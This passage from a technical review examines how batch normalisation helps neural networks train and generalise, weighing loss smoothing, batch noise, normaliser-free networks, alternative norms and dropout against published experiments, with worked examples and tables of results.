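They also tried a single BN layer after the last residual block. The network trained at learning rates up to 0.03 and reached 90.1% accuracy, about two thirds of the improvement from full BN. If full BN reached about 93%, as group normalisation did, the network without BN must have reached about 84%. Dauphin and Cubuk added a single BN layer in the same place and recovered 69% of BN's gain on ImageNet, which they attributed to a smaller embedding. The same change therefore supports both views. But Dauphin and Cubuk's network already used Fixup, so larger steps are less likely to explain its improvement.

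Removing γ and β from every BN layer lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Most of BN's advantage in this network remained without γ, so shrinking γ cannot account for most of it.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, give a more general reason why BN allows large steps. They first tested Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation, that BN reduces internal covariate shift. They added noise after the BN layers of a VGG network and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without BN, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary BN.

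They then moved the weights different distances along the gradient and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Both changed less with BN. Early in training, the gradient was nearly a hundred times more stable by their measure, which allows longer steps because the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance.

They also prove a bound for a BN layer added after a layer of weights. Let g be the vector of loss gradients with respect to one unit's output on each of the M examples, and let ŷ be the normalised activations. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the unit's activations before BN is at most

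(γ²/σ²) · [‖g‖² − (Σ gᵢ)²/M − (Σ gᵢŷᵢ)²/M]

For the toy unit, ŷ is −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 and σ is 5. If g = (1, 0, 0, 2), then ‖g‖² = 5 and the subtracted terms are 9/4 = 2.25 and 1.96/4 = 0.49. With γ = 5, BN doesn't change the scale of the activations, but it still reduces the squared gradient norm from 5 to 2.26. The subtracted terms correspond to moving all four activations by the same amount and to stretching them around their mean. BN cancels both changes, so the loss is flat in those directions.

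With γ = 2 the bound falls further, to 0.36. A small γ can therefore make training easier, independently of any regularising effect. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, also find that BN flattens the loss, and they calculate the largest learning rate that ensures convergence. In their experiments, networks with smaller γ reached a lower loss after the same number of epochs.

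These results explain faster training better than they explain generalisation. The VGG network reached a test accuracy of 83% with BN and 80% without it, or 92% and 88% with data augmentation. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that a smoother loss may lead training to flatter minima, but leave this conjecture to future work. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) shows that BN training with a fixed learning rate eventually converges about as fast as training with a carefully tuned one, but it also leaves generalisation as an open problem.

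### Dividing by other norms

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether BN's exact formula matters. They subtracted the mean as BN does, but divided the activations by their average L^1, L^2 or L^∞ norm. All three versions trained about as well as BN in the VGG network and made the loss similarly smooth. In a 25-layer linear network, the L^1 version did better than BN.

The toy batch shows why the choice of p makes so little difference. Its deviations from the mean are −7, −1, 1 and 7.

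| Measure of spread | Value | Normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute deviation (from L^1) | 4 | −1.75, −0.25, 0.25, 1.75 |
| Standard deviation (from L^2) | 5 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| Largest absolute deviation (L^∞) | 7 | −1, −0.14, 0.14, 1 |

The rows differ only by a scale factor, which γ can absorb. This factor varies somewhat between batches and units because it depends on how the activations are distributed. But every norm doubles when the activations double, so every version is scale-invariant. The argument still holds if the norms are computed before subtracting the mean, as Santurkar and colleagues did, although the numbers change.

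The choice of p matters much more in a penalty than in a normaliser. Suppose the weights (3, 0) and (2, 2) fit the data equally well. An L^1 penalty is lower for (3, 0), which has norm 3, than for (2, 2), which has norm 4. An L^2 penalty is lower for (2, 2), because its norm is about 2.83 and the norm of (3, 0) is still 3. A normaliser creates no such difference, because it cancels the norm. The experiments with L^p normalisers are therefore not evidence that BN resembles an L^p penalty, or that the value of p in a penalty is unimportant. They also compare how well the networks train, whereas a penalty is meant to improve performance on unseen data.

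Hoffer and colleagues chose other norms for a similar reason. They suggested that BN's main function is to cancel the scale of the preceding weights, so any scale-invariant operation whose outputs have the same scale as BN's should be able to replace it. Their L^1 version matched BN on ImageNet, but their L^∞ version was somewhat less robust to noise, as we would expect from a measure that depends on a single example. Using the average of the ten largest deviations instead of the single largest closed the gap.

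Without the constant √(π/2) in the L^1 version, the network took more than twice as long to reach a given validation error, even though the constant is only about 1.25. Omitting it slowed training because γ, which could have compensated, needs time to adjust.

The practical reason for using L^1 is that it avoids computing squares and square roots. Hoffer and colleagues found that it worked in 16-bit arithmetic, where ordinary BN failed because large sums of squares overflowed. *L1-Norm Batch Normalization for Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes the same replacement, also for cheaper hardware.

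### Flatter minima without gradient noise

In the learning-rate account, noise in SGD leads training to flat minima. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, derive a bias towards flat minima without this noise. They study full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, in a network with normalisation and weight decay.

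They define the sharpness of a minimum as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, after rescaling the weights to length 1. They rescale because enlarging the weights of a scale-invariant network makes any minimum look flatter without changing the function it computes.

A one-dimensional example shows how step size and sharpness interact. If the loss is 5x², its curvature is 10, and each gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 10η. At η = 0.19 this factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks towards 0. At η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and the oscillations grow. For x to shrink, η must be below 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.2 here.

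Once the normalised network fits its training data, weight decay raises the effective learning rate until it reaches the limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. The weights then start to swing across the valley of minima, and each pair of swings moves them slightly towards a flatter part of the valley. Growing swings lower the effective learning rate again, as in the cycles that Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues observed.

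In this theory, the weight decay coefficient λ mainly sets how fast the weights move towards flatter minima, because each step moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to ηλ. In a penalty, by contrast, a larger λ gives a smaller norm but a worse fit.

The experiments fit the theory only in part. Lyu and colleagues trained a VGG-11 with BN on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent. It classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps, sharpness fell and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose to 84.3%. It reached only 66.4% without weight decay and 56.8% without normalisation. Normalisation and weight decay therefore both matter, and full-batch training rules out batch noise as the cause. But most of the improvement came after training became unstable, whereas the theorem describes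 small, regular swings close to the minima.

For one simple model, this process leads to the same solution as a norm constraint. Lyu and colleagues apply BN to the output of a linear regression with far more inputs than training examples, and fix γ and β to match the mean and spread of the labels. Many linear models then fit the data exactly, and the flattest minimum is the one whose weights have the smallest L^2 norm. For example, if the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fitted the data, training would favour (1, 2).

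The norm that becomes small is that of the complete linear model, after BN has rescaled the weights, so this result does not contradict van Laarhoven's argument that an L^2 penalty in front of a BN layer cannot simplify the function. The result also differs from ridge regression, which accepts some training error to reduce the norm further. The optimisation view and the norm view can therefore predict the same network in this case, although they explain differently how training reaches it. For deep networks, Lyu and colleagues do not show that the flattest minimum has the smallest value of any particular norm.

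### Residual networks without normalisation

If BN's benefits are separable, other techniques should be able to provide each one separately. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, started with one benefit, the ability to train very deep networks. Without BN, the variance of a residual network's activations doubles with each block. With BN, it grows by only about 1 per block, because each block normalises its input before adding its result. The hundredth block therefore contributes only about 1% of the total variance, and the skip connection dominates.

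To reproduce this without BN, De and Smith used a method they call SkipInit, which multiplies the output of each block by a learned number that starts at zero. The table gives mean test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after tuning the learning rate for each network.

| Layers | BN | SkipInit | Multiplier starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 94.7 | 94.2 | failed to train |
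| 1,000 | 94.6 | 94.3 | failed to train |

The best learning rate with SkipInit was 0.25 at every depth, so Bjorck and colleagues needed a tiny rate largely because of how they initialised the network. With suitable initialisation, the difference between a deep network with BN and one without it falls from the roughly nine points estimated above to half a point or less.

De and Smith also challenge the claim that BN helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. In a 16-layer network with small batches, the best rates with and without BN were similar, and far below the largest rate at which training was stable, but BN still gave higher test accuracy. The BN network benefited from its tolerance for high rates only with large batches. Their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 show the same pattern, based on the best accuracy from several learning rates with one run at each rate.

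| Method | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Fixup | 74.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| SkipInit | 74.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Fixup with dropout | 75.8 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| SkipInit with dropout | 75.6 | 75.5 | 72.7 |

At a batch size of 256, a network with a good initialisation and no BN almost matches one with BN, and adding dropout makes it better than the BN network. The table has no row for BN with dropout, so it does not show that networks without BN are better when both have the same regulariser.

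Another problem is that ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive. As a result, each channel's average activation drifts away from zero as depth increases, and different images produce increasingly similar activations. BN removes this drift by subtracting the mean. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) instead uses scaled weight standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each filter's weights and divides them by their standard deviation. The paper also scales each block's input and output by fixed numbers calculated in advance.

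These networks had higher training accuracy than BN networks but lower test accuracy. To close the gap, Brock, De and Smith added dropout and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training. With this extra regularisation, both 288-layer networks reached 79.5% on ImageNet, up from 78.1% without BN and 78.8% with it. The 78.1% figure comes from only three of five runs, because training collapsed in the other two. At this depth, the extra regularisation improved the BN network half as much as the network without BN, although they describe its effect on BN networks as insubstantial.

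The name "normaliser-free" is slightly misleading for these networks. Scaled weight standardisation fixes the L^2 norm of each filter's weights (apart from a learned gain) and makes the original weights scale-invariant. Compared with BN networks, they therefore lack batch statistics and direct control of the activations, but they still have a norm constraint on the weights. Such a constraint appears to work much better when the network also controls the mean and variance of its activations, which may help to explain why WN did so badly in Gitman and Ginsburg's ResNet-50, where activations grew from layer to layer.

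A follow-up paper, *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021), addressed the instability that large batches and strong data augmentation had caused in training. Its method shortens a unit's gradient whenever its length exceeds a set fraction, typically 1%, of the length of the unit's weights. If the weights have length 5 and the gradient has length 0.2, the method shortens the gradient to 0.05. This prevents a single step from changing the weights too much, and it allowed training with batches of 4,096.

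Brock and colleagues report that the resulting networks, called NFNets, overfitted dramatically without strong regularisation. They used dropout rates from 20% in the smallest network to 50% in the largest. They also used three kinds of data augmentation, which raised the smallest network's ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 83.6%. The best NFNet reached 86.5%, a record at the time for training without extra data. The same networks with BN were slightly less accurate.

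### Transformers without normalisation

The usual normalisers in transformers have no batch noise, so replacing them can test only whether a network needs statistics at all. Zhu and co-workers' *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a learned scale, and γ and β have their usual roles. The function tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. *SCALAR* (2025) gives as motivation that layer normalisation in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along a similar S-shaped curve. According to its summary, transformers with DyT perform as well as or better than those with normalisation, which suggests that squashing extreme activations may matter more than standardising them.

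DyT is not scale-invariant. With α = 0.1, activations of 3 and 17 give tanh values of 0.29 and 0.94, and doubling the activations changes these values to 0.54 and almost 1. The effective learning rate of scale-invariant weights therefore cannot explain why DyT works. DyT does limit the size of activations, since every output stays within |γ| of β. This limit is a ceiling on an L^∞ norm, which makes DyT closer to the activation view than to the other two penalty views.

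*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search for a better function. The best one found was Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped function and s is a learned shift. Derf outperformed layer normalisation, RMSNorm and DyT on tasks including image recognition, speech and DNA sequences. The analysis attributes most of the improvement to better generalisation rather than a closer fit to the training data. A fixed curve can therefore affect generalisation without computing statistics or adding a penalty to the loss.

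It is less certain that such functions can keep very deep networks stable. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) points out that DyT does not actively stop activation variance from growing with depth, and that gradients can vanish where tanh levels off. Its method keeps tanh but sets the input range from each token's statistics, which restores part of what DyT removed. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) proposes a normalisation-free design for convolutional networks and transformers.

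### The gap between networks that both train well

Supporters of the penalty views can accept most of this evidence. Luo and colleagues, who proposed gamma decay, also find that BN allows a larger maximum learning rate. They disagree with the optimisation view about the gap that remains when the network without BN also trains well.

In several experiments, BN's advantage on unseen data cannot come from a better fit to the training data, because the network without BN fits that data at least as well. This was true of the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, the Fixup ResNet-50 of Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, and the networks with scaled weight standardisation. De and Smith found the same with SkipInit, which reached a lower training loss than BN at batch sizes up to about 1,000 but had a lower test accuracy.

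Proponents of the optimisation view can argue that training with BN finds a different solution among those that fit. Gradient noise is an unlikely cause of the difference, because the learning rates in De and Smith's small-batch experiments were similar. Sharpness could still explain it, because two networks can train at the same learning rate and end in minima of different sharpness.

Results with much more data also favour the view that BN acts as a regulariser. Brock and colleagues trained residual networks on 300 million labelled images before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. At the lowest image resolution, the ResNet-50 reached 79.5% accuracy without BN and 78.1% with it, and the networks without BN were also more accurate at every other depth and resolution. A regulariser should matter less, and may even do harm, when there is enough data to prevent overfitting. If BN helped mainly by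 making optimisation easier, the networks with BN should still have been more accurate.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on the training recipe. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, BN led Fixup by 4.0 points in Zhang, Dauphin and Ma's experiments, 2.6 in Dauphin and Cubuk's, and 0.2 in De and Smith's at a batch size of 256. These experiments used different versions of the network and different settings, so better tuning may also close part of the gap that a penalty closes in one of them.

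The techniques that closed the gap are also not specifically norm penalties. Brock and colleagues needed stronger regularisation for their larger NFNets, and they increased dropout because changing the weight decay was ineffective. This is only weak evidence against an L^2 penalty, because weight decay on scale-invariant weights mainly changes the step size. A better test would replace the dropout in one of these networks with Dauphin and Cubuk's penalty on the embedding.

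## Does the benefit depend on batch noise? Tests with batch size and population statistics

The networks without BN that fit their training data well but trail BN on unseen images all lack batch noise. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, reports the common belief that BN networks generalise better because of this noise. If so, a BN network should generalise less well with larger batches or population statistics, and a suitable penalty or artificial noise should reverse the loss.

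Testing this is difficult because SGD averages the gradient over the same batch that BN uses to compute the mean and standard deviation, so a larger batch reduces both gradient noise and batch noise. The most informative experiments change only the normalisation batch, which is the set of examples that share one mean and standard deviation.

### Population statistics plus gamma decay

Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BN at batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. The larger batch gave a higher validation loss and lower accuracy, which they attribute to weaker batch noise. However, they also raised the learning rate eightfold and made an eighth as many updates per epoch, so noise is not the only possible cause.

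They then trained the network with PN, estimating the population statistics from 10,000 training images, and added gamma decay with a strength computed from the data. On CIFAR-10 this did better than BN with a batch size of 128. On ImageNet with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the two were comparable. A network can therefore perform about as well without batch noise, at least if it has this penalty.

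Luo and colleagues describe no run of PN without gamma decay, so the experiment does not show that the penalty made the difference. PN alone would have to do worse to show that. If it matched BN, neither the noise nor the penalty would matter much in this network. PN with gamma decay also did slightly better than BN on CIFAR-10, although the theory treats the two as equivalent and so predicts a tie. PN may have had a somewhat stronger penalty than BN, or it may have avoided some harmful effect of the noise.

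Luo and colleagues also tested the two sources of noise separately, in a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They added either subtraction of the batch mean or division by the batch standard deviation to weight normalisation. Each improved generalisation, and they concluded that both kinds of noise help. But subtracting the mean also centres the activations, and dividing by the standard deviation also controls their scale. Repeating both tests with population statistics would have shown how much of the improvement came from noise.

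### Ghost batches

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, introduced ghost batch normalisation, which splits a large gradient batch into small groups and normalises each group with its own statistics. This separates the batch size used to compute the gradient from the one used for normalisation. They used groups of 128 within batches of 4,096. The table gives validation accuracies, in per cent, for four of their six small-image networks. The small batch has 256 images for the Wide ResNet and 128 for the others.

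| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch, adjusted learning rate | Plus ghost BN | Plus more updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Wide ResNet-16-4, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |

Ghost BN added between 0.05 and 2.9 points across the six networks. After the learning rate was adjusted, it closed 78% of the remaining gap in the VGG network but only 3% in the small convolutional network. Training for as many updates as in the small-batch runs closed nearly all of the rest. Batch noise therefore explains part of the damage from large batches, and very little of it in some networks.

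*A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that such studies did not apply the same techniques to the small-batch networks. Ghost BN can help those networks too, so the comparison may understate the gap between large and small batches. This weakens the claim to have solved the large-batch problem, though the benefit to small-batch networks is further evidence that batch noise regularises.

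Summers and Dinneen applied ghost BN to ordinary batches of at most 128 images. With the best group size, accuracy improved by 5.8% on Caltech-256 and 0.84% on CIFAR-100. It did not improve on SVHN, where the network hardly overfitted. They had predicted that an intermediate group size would work best, because very small groups would regularise too much and large ones too little. Their results matched this prediction.

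Shekhovtsov and Flach instead reduced the noise, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient batch of 32 images. In one run BN computed its statistics over those 32 images, and in another over the same 32 plus 992 randomly chosen ones. The larger normalisation batch lowered validation accuracy from 93.0% to 92.4%. Both figures fluctuate by about 0.3 points, so the difference is only suggestive. On the test images, this network reached 92.7% with BN and 90.7% without normalisation. If the two sets of images are comparable, reducing the noise removed about a third of BN's benefit.

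In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a gradient batch of 1,024 and normalisation batches from 2 to 1,024. The error on unseen images was lowest for normalisation batches of 32 to 128. Only the normalisation batch size changed between runs, so this is the clearest sign that moderate batch noise helps on a large dataset.

Even so, group size affects more than noise. Summers and Dinneen prove that within a group of B examples no normalised activation can exceed √(B − 1) in absolute value, because each example contributes to the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it. The limit is 1.73 for a group of four, like the toy batch, 5.6 for 32 examples and 32 for 1,024. With population statistics there is no limit. Smaller groups therefore limit the L^∞ norm of the normalised activations more tightly. This probably matters less in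 convolutional layers, where B is larger because it also counts the positions in each image.

### When small batches do harm

Very small normalisation batches lower accuracy. Wu and Johnson show that most of this loss comes from switching to population statistics at test time, not from excessive regularisation. Population statistics can differ greatly from the statistics of a very small batch.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an error of 23.5% with a normalisation batch of 32, and 35.5% with a normalisation batch of 2 and the usual moving averages at test time. Computing the population statistics more carefully, from 10,000 images and the final weights, reduced the error for the batch of 2 to 32.0%. In a similar experiment, using batch statistics at test time as well removed about another 6.5 points. Together, these two changes remove about 10 points of the 12-point increase in error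 without altering how the network trains.

Batch statistics are rarely practical at test time, so Wu and Johnson also tried removing the mismatch during training. They trained with BN for 80 epochs, then fixed the population statistics and used them for the last 20, so that the weights could adapt to the statistics used for prediction. The network trained with groups of 2 then had an error of 25.2%.

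The remaining loss comes partly from optimisation. Wu and Johnson found that error on the training images also rose as the groups shrank, even when they measured it with batch statistics. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) likewise distinguishes slower, less stable training from the mismatch at test time. A poor result with groups of 2 or 4 is therefore weak evidence about whether the milder noise in groups of 32 or 128 acts as a penalty.

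Batch statistics can also carry useful information, so the mismatch with population statistics is not only due to inaccurate estimates. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, trained an ImageNet classifier on batches made up of two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. Accuracy on unseen images was 67%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary random batches. It improved when the test batches also contained pairs, which suggests that the network had learned to use each image's partner as a clue. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) finds that batch statistics can also transmit information between distant positions in an image, and that population statistics prevent this.

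### Training with population statistics

The simplest test of the noise theory would be to train with the moving averages that BN already keeps for test time. Ioffe reports that this makes training diverge. The gradient treats the averages as constants, so a step may change the output by enlarging the weights. The averages then adjust and cancel the change, and the next step enlarges the weights again. With ordinary BN, the gradient includes the weights' effect on the mean and standard deviation, so it has no component in a direction that normalisation would cancel.

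Ioffe's alternative, batch renormalisation, uses moving averages to compute the outputs but still passes the gradient through the batch statistics. If μ and σ are the moving averages, the normalised activation is

(x − μ_B)/σ_B · r + d, with r = σ_B/σ and d = (μ_B − μ)/σ

The gradient treats r and d as constants. In the toy example, the population estimates from the two batches are μ = 9 and σ = 4.76. The activation of 11 normalises to 0.2 in the first batch and 1 in the second. The correction changes both values to 0.42, so the output no longer depends on which other examples are in the batch.

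Ioffe tested this on an Inception network with normalisation batches of 32. After 5,000 steps of ordinary BN, Ioffe gradually relaxed the limits on r and d, reaching the final limits after 40,000 steps. From then on, the limits affected only a small fraction of the corrections. The network reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.3% with BN. Removing most of the noise from the outputs did not reduce accuracy, even though Ioffe added no penalty to replace it.

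This is the closest thing to the control missing from Luo and colleagues' experiment, and it counts against the idea that batch noise is important on ImageNet. Ioffe also fixed γ at 1, so gamma decay had nothing to shrink. The test is imperfect because the noise was still present early in training and the gradients still depended on the batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) states more generally that under BN no example has a gradient independent of the other examples in its batch. With groups of 4, batch renormalisation raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.5%, still below the result for groups of 32. Noise in the gradients may explain the remaining gap.

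Fixing the statistics late in training, by contrast, can hurt performance. When the normalisation batch was large enough, Wu and Johnson's networks did worse with fixed statistics in the last 20 epochs than with ordinary BN throughout. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, validation loss also rose when plain SGD replaced BN near the end of training. Both results are consistent with removing a regulariser, but fixing the statistics also removes scale invariance and so changes the effective learning rate. Batch renormalisation largely avoids this problem, so it is a better test of the effect of noise.

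### Adding noise to other normalisers

If batch noise is what other normalisers lack, adding it should improve them. Shekhovtsov and Flach tried this with WN and with analytic normalisation. Analytic normalisation estimates each unit's population mean and standard deviation by passing the training set's statistics through the layers with approximate formulas, so it is close to PN and has no batch noise.

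They first measured the noise in a trained BN network. In a typical layer, the factor by which BN rescaled an activation varied by 2% to 7%. They then retrained the network with each of the other normalisers plus Gaussian noise of the same size. The noise noticeably improved results with WN but made no significant difference to analytic normalisation. This suggests that noise as weak as BN's adds little once a network has good estimates of the population statistics.

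More noise worked better. When Shekhovtsov and Flach made the amount of noise in each layer a trainable parameter, it settled at 18% to 61% in every layer but the last. Test accuracy was then 94.4% with analytic normalisation and 93.5% with WN, compared with 92.7% for standard BN. Part of this gain came from resetting the weight vectors to length 1 after each step, which by itself raised BN to 94.1%. They concluded that the way normalisation reparametrises the weights, and its interaction with SGD, mattered more than the noise.

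Labatie, Masters and colleagues (2021), in *Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence*, used ordinary regularisation in place of noise. Their method, proxy normalisation, adds a correction to group normalisation that stops the activations in a channel from becoming nearly constant in deep layers. It uses no batch statistics. They trained every network on ImageNet with and without extra regularisation, with these validation accuracies in per cent:

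| Network | BN | BN, extra regularisation | Proxy | Proxy, extra regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

Extra regularisation changed accuracy with BN by between −0.5 and +0.2 points, but improved accuracy with proxy normalisation by 0.4 to 1.3 points. We would expect this if batch noise already supplied some regularisation. But the need for regularisation varies, and the ResNet-50 with proxy normalisation matched BN without any replacement for the noise. Without proxy normalisation, the ResNet-50 with group normalisation reached only 75.4%. Its deficit therefore came from how its activations behaved, and could be removed without noise.

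### Full-batch training with fixed groups

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the randomness from both the gradients and the normalisation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. BN still computed its statistics over small blocks of images, but each block contained the same images throughout training.

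A naive version of this gave 75.42% accuracy, compared with 95.70% for SGD. Training for ten times as many epochs with a gentler learning rate schedule raised accuracy to 87.36%, and limiting the length of the gradient raised it to 93.85%. Geiping and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared L^2 norm of each block's gradient and doubled the learning rate. The network reached 95.54% with blocks of 128 and 95.68% with blocks of 32, about as good as SGD.

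Random cropping and flipping of the images still slightly changed the statistics of each block. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues trained on a fixed set of ten altered copies of every image. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD sampling from the same copies. Good generalisation on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't require fresh noise, provided that something replaces it.

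The replacement was a kind of norm penalty, applied to the gradient rather than to the weights, γ or the activations. When Geiping and colleagues added it to ordinary SGD, accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, so SGD apparently already has most of the penalty's effect.

Fixed blocks group each image with the same other images in every epoch, but they do not remove gamma decay. Dividing the training set into blocks of 128 gives about 390 means and standard deviations for each unit, and these vary about as much as those of random batches. The average loss over the blocks therefore contains nearly the same ζγ² term that Luo and colleagues derive for BN.

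Comparing fixed and reshuffled groups therefore shows what this change contributes beyond the average penalty. The table gives validation accuracies in per cent. The full-batch result includes the gradient penalty with blocks of 32.

| Training and normaliser | Fixed groups | Reshuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, BN | 95.25 | 95.70 |
| SGD, group normalisation | 94.44 | 94.55 |
| Full batch, BN | 95.68 | 95.91 |

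Group normalisation is a useful control because it does not use the other images in the batch. Reshuffling raised accuracy by 0.11 points with group normalisation, less than the variation between runs, and by 0.45 points with BN. This supports Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why better shuffling helped their original BN network. In full-batch training every image contributes to every gradient, so reshuffling cannot help SGD sample the data better. Reshuffling still raised accuracy by 0.23 points in the ResNet-18 and by 0.16 to 0.53 points in four other networks, although it also changed the blocks used for the gradient penalty.

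With fixed groups, a network can learn to exploit the mean and standard deviation of each image's group, much as Ioffe's classifier exploited pairs. Reshuffling prevents this, but a penalty that depends only on the size of γ cannot, because it contains no information about which images appear together.

### Must helpful noise act as a norm penalty?

In these experiments, batch noise contributed an estimated half a point or so on CIFAR-10. BN led group normalisation by 1.15 points in Geiping and colleagues' SGD runs with reshuffling and by 0.81 points without it, so most of the lead did not depend on fresh noise. On ImageNet, the estimates range from no benefit in Ioffe's network to a modest one in Wu and Johnson's. The gain on Caltech-256 was much larger, as we would expect of a regulariser on a small dataset, but it came from adding more noise than ordinary BN produces.

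Noise can help without making anything smaller. Shekhovtsov and Flach point out that noise of a fixed size can enlarge the weights in a network without normalisation. Doubling the weights entering a ReLU layer and halving those leaving it keeps the function unchanged but halves the influence of the noise, so training can favour larger weights entering the layer. With BN, this rescaling doesn't reduce the influence of the noise, because the noise is proportional to the spread of the activations and γ multiplies both.

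The network can still change how far apart it places different examples relative to that spread. Suppose a unit with β = 0 gives two examples normalised activations of −0.2 and 0.2, and later layers classify them by sign. At a batch size of 32, the error in the batch mean is typically 0.177, so one of the two falls on the wrong side of zero in about a quarter of batches. If the normalised activations were −1 and 1, this would practically never happen. Doubling γ makes no difference in either case. The noise therefore favours features that separate the examples clearly, which resembles a preference for large margins more than one for small parameters.

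Gamma decay can produce the same preference, because its strength ζ depends on the curvature of the loss. In a logistic classifier with β = 0, the curvature is 0.09 for an example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.9. Doubling γ raises the probability to about 0.988 and lowers the curvature to 0.012. Although γ² is four times as large, the example's contribution to ζγ² falls by almost half. The noise term can therefore favour a larger γ for examples that the network classifies confidently, whereas an ordinary squared penalty with a fixed λ always favours a smaller one.

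## Does dropout duplicate batch normalisation or add to it?

Like BN, dropout adds noise to activations, but engineers set its strength directly. Ioffe and Szegedy removed dropout when they introduced BN, and later image networks such as ResNet and DenseNet achieved their best results with BN and no dropout. One explanation is that the two methods provide the same regularisation. If so, dropout should help most where BN's effect is weak or absent.

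### Dropout as a weighted L^2 penalty

Suppose a linear unit has weights 2 and 2 and receives the features 3 and 1, so its output is 8. Dropout at a rate of 50% sets each feature to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The output is then 0, 4, 12 or 16 with equal probability, so its average is still 8 and its variance is 40. This variance adds 40 to the average squared-error loss, whatever the correct output is.

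For features x_j with weights w_j, a dropout rate of δ adds

δ/(1 − δ) · Σ w_j² x_j²

to the average squared error on an example. Over the whole dataset, this is a squared L^2 penalty that weights each w_j² by the mean square of its feature. In the example, the larger feature contributes 36 and the smaller one 4. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, examined the objective that dropout implicitly minimises, and used a Gaussian approximation to avoid sampling the noise. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that for linear regression the result is exactly ridge regression on features rescaled to equal size.

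This penalty doesn't change if a feature doubles and its weight halves. Weight decay on the final layer and the embedding L^2 penalty both lack this property when used alone. If a BN layer feeds the final layer directly, the mean square of feature j is γ_j² + β_j², so dropout between the two penalises

δ/(1 − δ) · Σ w_j² (γ_j² + β_j²)

In this special case, dropout is a joint penalty on the final weights and BN's scale and shift parameters.

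For other losses, Wager and colleagues use the same second-order expansion that Luo and colleagues later applied to batch noise. The middle term of the expansion, which Luo and colleagues had to argue away, is exactly zero here because dropout does not change the average input. In a logistic classifier the penalty on half the scale used for ridge regression is

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_ij² w_j²

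where the sum runs over examples i and features j, and p_i is the predicted probability. An example adds nothing to the penalty on w_j if feature j is zero, and very little if the prediction is confident. Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare but informative features, whereas an ordinary L^2 penalty charges the same for a weight however rarely its feature appears.

Wager and colleagues compared dropout with a well-tuned L^2 penalty on data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. Dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples with some active informative features, and the L^2 penalty reached 66%. The figures were 55% and 53% over all test examples. Dropout and an L^2 penalty can therefore favour different classifiers even in a one-layer model.

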